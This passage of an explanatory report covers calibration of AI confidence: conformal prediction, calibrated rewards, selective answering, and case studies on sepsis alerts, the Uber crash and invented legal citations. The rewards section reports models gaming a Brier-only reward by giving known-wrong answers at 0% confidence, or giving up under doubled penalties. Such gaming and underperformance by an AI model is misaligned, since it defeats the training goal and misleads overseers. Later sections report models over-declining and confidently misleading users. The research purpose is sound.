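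If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. In 90 of those 100 positions, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the model's confidence is, although a worse model will generally produce larger sets.

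The 90% is an average over all cases, so the rate can be much lower for some kinds of case. For example, if the sets contain the right answer for 95% of 900 ordinary photos and only 45% of 100 unusual ones, the average is still 90%.

The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the old ones. The classifier that told cows from camels by the ground was 99% confident in every answer and right 99% of the time, so about 98 of its 99 scores would be 0.01. The cutoff would therefore be 0.01, and every set would contain a single animal. On the coast, half of those sets would be wrong. A further problem for chatbots is that open questions have no short list of possible answers to include or leave out.

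### Training with calibrated rewards

If post-training makes models overconfident, developers can change the reward. An easier step is to change how they ask a model for its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely the answer was to be right reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 percentage points on average, depending on the form of the question. This needs no labels or retraining, but it works by lowering confidence, so it would presumably make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

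Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and then a confidence *q*. Their method, RLCR, combines the usual point for a right answer with the Brier score as a penalty:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

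$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The first term grows with *p*, and the second is zero only when the stated confidence equals *p*. The best strategy is therefore to give the most probable answer and report its true probability.

The reward must include the point for a right answer, because with the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* trained a small Qwen model with only the penalty, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. Doubling the penalty in RLCR's formula also makes giving up a better choice than answering honestly whenever *p* is below 50%, because the expected reward of an honest answer becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is then negative. In one test, doubling the penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on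 easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

The same paper connects these rewards to the threshold rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for grading. RLCR's reward equals the average score a model would get under that rule if the grader picked the threshold *t* at random, with density 2(1 − *t*), and the model answered whenever its stated confidence exceeded *t*.

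Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with paragraphs of text, some of which had the relevant paragraphs removed. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets. RLCR got 62.1% of the familiar questions right, compared with 63.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. They also compared its stated confidence with other ways of scoring answers, all applied to the ordinarily trained model:

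| Source of confidence | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, familiar questions | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Computed probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Second language model trained as a classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
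| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

RLCR had the lowest calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, but at 0.21 the error was still large. On those datasets, the model's confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. Some of the improvement came from asking the model to write about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that step, the calibration error on familiar questions was 0.09, and the responses were less than half as long.

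Later work disputes whether RLCR preserves accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and found that RLCR reduced its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, from 40.0% to 32.8%. Across five tests, accuracy fell only about one point, from 57.4% to 56.5%. They argue that when a model is overconfident, training steps that raise accuracy tend to worsen calibration, and vice versa. This is consistent with the result about the best strategy, since a reward can be highest for the right behavior and still be hard to maximize through training.

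Their alternative rewards the tokens that state the confidence separately from the tokens of the reasoning and answer. The confidence reward depends partly on how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. Averaged over the five tests, accuracy was 60.8% and calibration error was 0.13, compared with 0.14 for RLCR. These tests covered only mathematics, and further tests covered only programming, so they don't show whether the method also generalises better to other subjects.

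Other successors change what the model is rewarded for. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) bases the calibration reward on how much a model's answers agree in meaning. Early in training, that reward alone can favour varied but mostly wrong answers, so its weight starts low and rises as right answers become more common. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses both the confidence a model states in its reasoning and its confidence in the answer.

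### What each method needs

The choice of method often depends on how much of the model a developer can access. A hospital that uses a commercial model through a programming interface may see only the text it produces, so it cannot use probes or retrain the model.

| Method | Labelled examples | Access to the model | Extra computation per question | When new cases differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Some | Logits | Almost none | The temperature may no longer fit |
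| Ensemble or vote | None beyond training | Several models | One run per model | Often still helps, but shared errors remain |
| Semantic entropy | None | Text | About ten answers, plus comparisons | Nothing to refit, but repeated errors remain |
| Probe | Many | Hidden states | Almost none | Ranking ability falls |
| Conformal prediction | Some | A score for every possible answer | Almost none | The guarantee no longer holds |
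| Calibrated rewards | Thousands | Parameters | A longer response | Better than ordinary training, but with large errors |

Methods that learn from labelled examples can correct errors that a model makes consistently, but what they learn may not apply elsewhere. Semantic entropy has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so it is sensible to combine it with a probe where the model's hidden states are available.

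Combining signals doesn't always improve the final answer, though. Althoubi weighted votes by signals such as token probabilities and response length, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset did significantly better than a simple majority vote. Damani and colleagues got better results when they weighted votes by stated confidence. Their model had learned to state its confidence accurately, which may explain the difference.

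### Deciding when to decline

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is above a threshold. Researchers evaluate it by coverage, the share of questions answered, and by the error rate among those answers.

The model in the earlier example got 49 of 50 questions right at 98% confidence and 41 of 50 right at 82%, so its error rate is 10% if it answers everything. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, the error rate falls to 2%, but coverage falls to 50%. The model avoids nine wrong answers by withholding 41 right ones. If declining does no harm in itself, this is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 4.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The ratio must be higher if somebody has to spend an hour finding each missing answer.

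The lowest error rate achievable at a given coverage depends on how well the confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. On the familiar questions in the table of RLCR's results, the computed probability of the answer had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR's confidence, although its calibration error was twelve times as large. Either score would therefore work for sending the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer, but calibration matters when someone has to choose a threshold in advance.

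Underconfidence makes a model decline too often. When Claude Fable 5 matched texts to their writers, it was so underconfident that a 75% confidence threshold would probably have withheld many right answers. Training can have the same effect. Some vision-language models learned to decline when images were missing, but then also declined for some valid images. An error rate doesn't show this problem unless it is reported with coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

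It is also unclear whether a model that lacks the information to answer should say so with full confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* leaves the question open. A guess that is right one time in five is useful to someone who can check it in a minute, but harmful to someone who acts on it without looking at the confidence.

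## What calibration failures mean for high-stakes use

Whether to act on an uncertain answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a model gives the wrong probability, even a careful person can make the wrong decision.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a probability *p* of being ill. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, or false positive, with a cost of $C_{FP}$. Sending an ill patient home is a miss, or false negative, with a cost of $C_{FN}$. The expected cost of treating is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and the expected cost of sending the patient home is $p\,C_{FN}$, so treating is better when

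$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a missed illness does 19 times as much harm as a needless treatment, the threshold for treatment is a probability of illness of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers follows from the same rule.

Now suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 2% risk when the true risk is 8%. The model predicts 20 ill patients. Because 2% is below the threshold, the doctor correctly follows the rule and sends everyone home, including 80 people who are ill. If a needless treatment counts as one unit of harm and a missed illness as 19, this decision does 80 × 19 = 1,520 units of harm, while treating everyone would have done 920.

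AUROC can't reveal calibration errors because it measures only how well a model ranks cases. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, warns that a clinical model can separate high-risk from low-risk patients reasonably well and still mislead doctors about how high each patient's risk is.

An error in a predicted probability changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold for acting. A doctor might order a cheap blood test for any risk above 1%, so a reported risk of 2% would lead to the right choice as long as the true risk is also above 1%. The same model can therefore be safe for one decision and dangerous for another with a different threshold.

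### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, compared with the 82% that random alerts at the same rate would have missed. Only about 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis whom the model caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis,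 it caught only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not treated in time.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The orders are therefore a shortcut that predicts sepsis well in old records but gives the doctor little new information.

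Results also varied widely between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, even though a good warning would be especially useful in those hospitals.

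Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues followed it in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. It was better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
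|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would miss many of the patients it catches at 14. The cutoffs would differ somewhat even with perfect calibration, because the hospitals treat different kinds of patients. But a doctor who read the scores as percent chances of sepsis would be misled. At Emory, every patient who triggered an alert had reached a score of at least 37, yet only 25% of them had sepsis.

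The table also shows why a high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

### Chatbots on medical questions

A language model's calibration can depend on the medical specialty, which is a problem for hospitals that use one. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. The models got between 84.6% and 91.1% right. Their average calibration error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration.

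Averaged across models, the error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A hundred questions per specialty is a small sample, so some of this difference may be noise. Still, an overall figure could hide a specialty in which a model's confidence is unreliable.

A model that is always 60% confident and right half the time has a calibration error of 0.10, but it is never highly confident. An error of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong, contrary to what Boie and colleagues suggest.

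Older chatbots did worse in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested them on questions about radiology reports. Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69.2% of its answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy did not exceed 0.124 for any model. In one case, adding the patient's age and medical history led to an answer that mentioned a rib fracture that the report did not confirm. As in the altered medical cases, the answer followed what was likely for such a patient rather than the text.

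### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car developed by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact:

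| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
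| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted an object's path from its label and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. As she walked steadily across the road, her label kept changing, and each time the software treated her as a new object with no history. It then predicted that she would stay still or, once it had briefly tracked her as a vehicle or bicycle, that she would follow the lane.

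The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, much like DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays, but the software was not designed to slow down in response. Her movement towards the car's lane was enough information for it to avoid her without identifying her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact. At that speed, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

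When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. It relied on the human operator to prevent the much greater harm of a missed hazard. During that second the car travelled nearly 19 metres. By then the software could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car struck the woman at 39 mph.

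The operator had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that she failed to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if a crash is unavoidable. The crash involved an early prototype, so it is weak evidence about how safe driverless cars are now.

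### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) gives this case, *Mata v. Avianca*, as an example of the fake citation, the best-known mistake AI makes in legal work. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases, which contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

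Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly includes decisions in which a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses inventions that nobody noticed or that the judge didn't mention, and it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material.

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace that would bring the full quarter to about 200. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and considers the total fairly small. But judges may also comment less often on a familiar problem, and recent decisions may take time to reach the database. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that legal hallucination rates have not fallen consistently from one GPT model to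 the next.

Lawyers make the same mistake, though most cases involve people representing themselves. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a case that didn't exist. A Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) traced the citation to an AI response that appeared during an internet search.

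Specialised tools that search legal databases before answering reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Suppose that looking up a citation costs $20 of a lawyer's time and filing an invented one costs $10,000. Under the threshold rule, the lawyer should check every citation with more than a 0.2% chance of being invented. No model's confidence is a good enough reason to skip the check, because even highly confident answers were wrong far more than 0.2% of the time in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

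Invented citations also appear in scientific papers, where an opponent or a judge is less likely to look them up. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them.

### How people respond to confident answers

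These mistakes reached courts and journals because people accepted the answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how wrong advice affects people who can decline to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some could see answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong on these questions. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

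The table shows how often participants declined to answer:

| Experiment | No payment, without AI | No payment, with AI | Payment, without AI | Payment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Across the groups without payment, access to AI lowered the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. The advice must therefore have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right, not just to answer wrongly where they would have said "I don't know". The effect was just as large in the fourth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results.

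The second experiment also measured confidence. Without AI or payment, participants' average confidence was 29.6% and they were right 28% of the time, so the two nearly matched. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9%, but they were right 10% of the time. The wrong advice had created a gap of about 66 percentage points.

With equal rewards and penalties, answering pays only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with AI reported 73.5% confidence, so by their own estimate answering was worthwhile. But their results imply an average loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for paid participants without AI. Payment made participants with AI ask for advice less often and give more right answers, but they still declined to answer far less often than participants without AI.

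Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the experiments don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general. Trusting a model that is usually right can be sensible, and newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly. People might also be more careful when more than 10 cents is at stake.

The wording of an answer affects how much people trust it, too. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

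Steyvers and colleagues then had the models phrase their explanations with low, medium or high certainty. When the phrasing matched the probability the model had computed, people's estimates became more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' usual phrasing had therefore left out useful information. However, the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People may overestimate models less on an ordinary mix of questions, most of which the models get right.

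People can also trust machines too little. When most alarms are false, as with the sepsis models, staff can start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue.

### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to test a model on local cases before relying on it. A hospital can run the model without showing its scores to doctors, then compare the predictions with what happened. This doesn't always take many patients. In the earlier example, the model would predict two ill patients in a group of 100, and the hospital would find about eight. If the true risk were 2%, eight or more cases would occur in about one in a thousand groups of that size. The hospital could then recalibrate the model and choose its own threshold.

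This test works only if the hospital learns what happened to the patients the model classified as healthy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. A patient whom both the model and the doctors missed would have counted as healthy, so the model's worst errors would not have appeared in the results.

Performance can also change later, so hospitals need to keep monitoring it. A model can also affect the data used to judge it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert becomes more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model arrived, which suggests this effect was small. They note, however, that there is no standard solution to this problem.

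The software around a model should also check that the model has received the right inputs. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* describes a test in which models classified breast tissue, apparently without being shown the images. Their accuracy was about 50%, close to random guessing, but their average confidence was 67.6 out of 100. They were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so a confidence threshold would not have caught the problem. A simple check for a missing file would have caught it, although that check would not detect a scan from the wrong patient.

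Epic advises against using its newer sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. At the University of Michigan, 30.1% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. Withholding the score is sensible, but the hospital needs another way to identify these patients.

When a case is doubtful, the system can refer it to a person, who needs enough time to review it. With the newer sepsis model, staff would assess four to eight patients for each one who had sepsis. If they had to act on individual alerts within 12 hours, there would be 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the workload but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

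The reviewer also has to be able to disagree with the model. The results of Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who see a confident answer first may stop considering whether they know enough. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the model's answer might help, but their experiments did not test this.

In law, software can do part of the checking. Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for comparing AI's work with court records. A database search can show that a case doesn't exist or that its name doesn't match the citation. Princeton CITP also lists subtler errors, such as misquotations and cited pages that don't support the claim. A person or program has to read the decision to find these.

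### Legal requirements

Boie and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

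Putting a person in charge does not guarantee effective oversight. Uber's test car had a human operator whose job was to take over in an emergency. An oversight rule is more likely to work if the person has time to act, knows when the model is unreliable and has a reason to stay alert.

Medical guidelines for publishing studies of prediction models now recommend that researchers assess calibration as well as ranking ability. These guidelines cover what researchers report, so a hospital can still install a model without testing it locally. Wong and colleagues write that US health systems commonly do this with sepsis tools.

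Courts can set more specific rules. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. The rule applies regardless of whether AI was involved or how confident it was. In 2019, the NTSB found that US federal guidance on automated driving provided no way to evaluate a system, and that some states had written their own testing requirements.

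### When a flawed model is still the better choice

Too much caution also does harm. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients an 8% risk when the true risk is 2%. The doctor treats all of them, and the 980 needless treatments cause 980 units of harm. Sending everyone home would have caused 380 units, from 20 missed cases at 19 units each. The mistake therefore adds 600 units of harm, the same as the opposite mistake in the first example.

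A poorly calibrated model can also be more useful than a well-calibrated one. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model divides them into two groups:

| Group | Patients | Ill | True risk | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 200 | 60 | 30% | 10% |
| Lower risk | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 0.8% |

A model can underestimate risk and still lead to better decisions than a perfectly calibrated one. In this example, a model divides 1,000 patients into a group of 200, of whom 60 are ill, and a group of 800, of whom 20 are ill. Its estimates are about a third of the true risks, but a doctor who treats patients above a 5% threshold still treats the first group and sends the second home. This causes 140 needless treatments and 20 missed illnesses, or 520 units of harm, counting 1 unit for each needless treatment and 19 for each missed illness. A perfectly calibrated model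 that gave everyone a risk of 8% would lead the doctor to treat all 1,000 patients, causing 920 units of harm. Recalibrating the first model would not change which patients the doctor treats.

A model's practical value depends on how it compares with what people would do without it. In the sepsis cases that Epic's newer model caught, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, depending on the health system. This is encouraging, but it leaves out the 40% of cases the model missed at that setting. Some doctors may also have ordered tests because of the alert, which would make the model's lead look longer than it was. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

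A model that declines too often also withholds good answers, as Boie and colleagues point out. How much this matters depends on what other help is available. A lawyer can do the research another way, but Hicks notes that people who represent themselves often use AI because they can't get a lawyer. If a chatbot refused to discuss their case, they would avoid its invented citations but also lose its correct explanations of deadlines and procedure. For them, a tool that answers and then checks its citations against court records is probably safer than an unchecked answer or no help at all.
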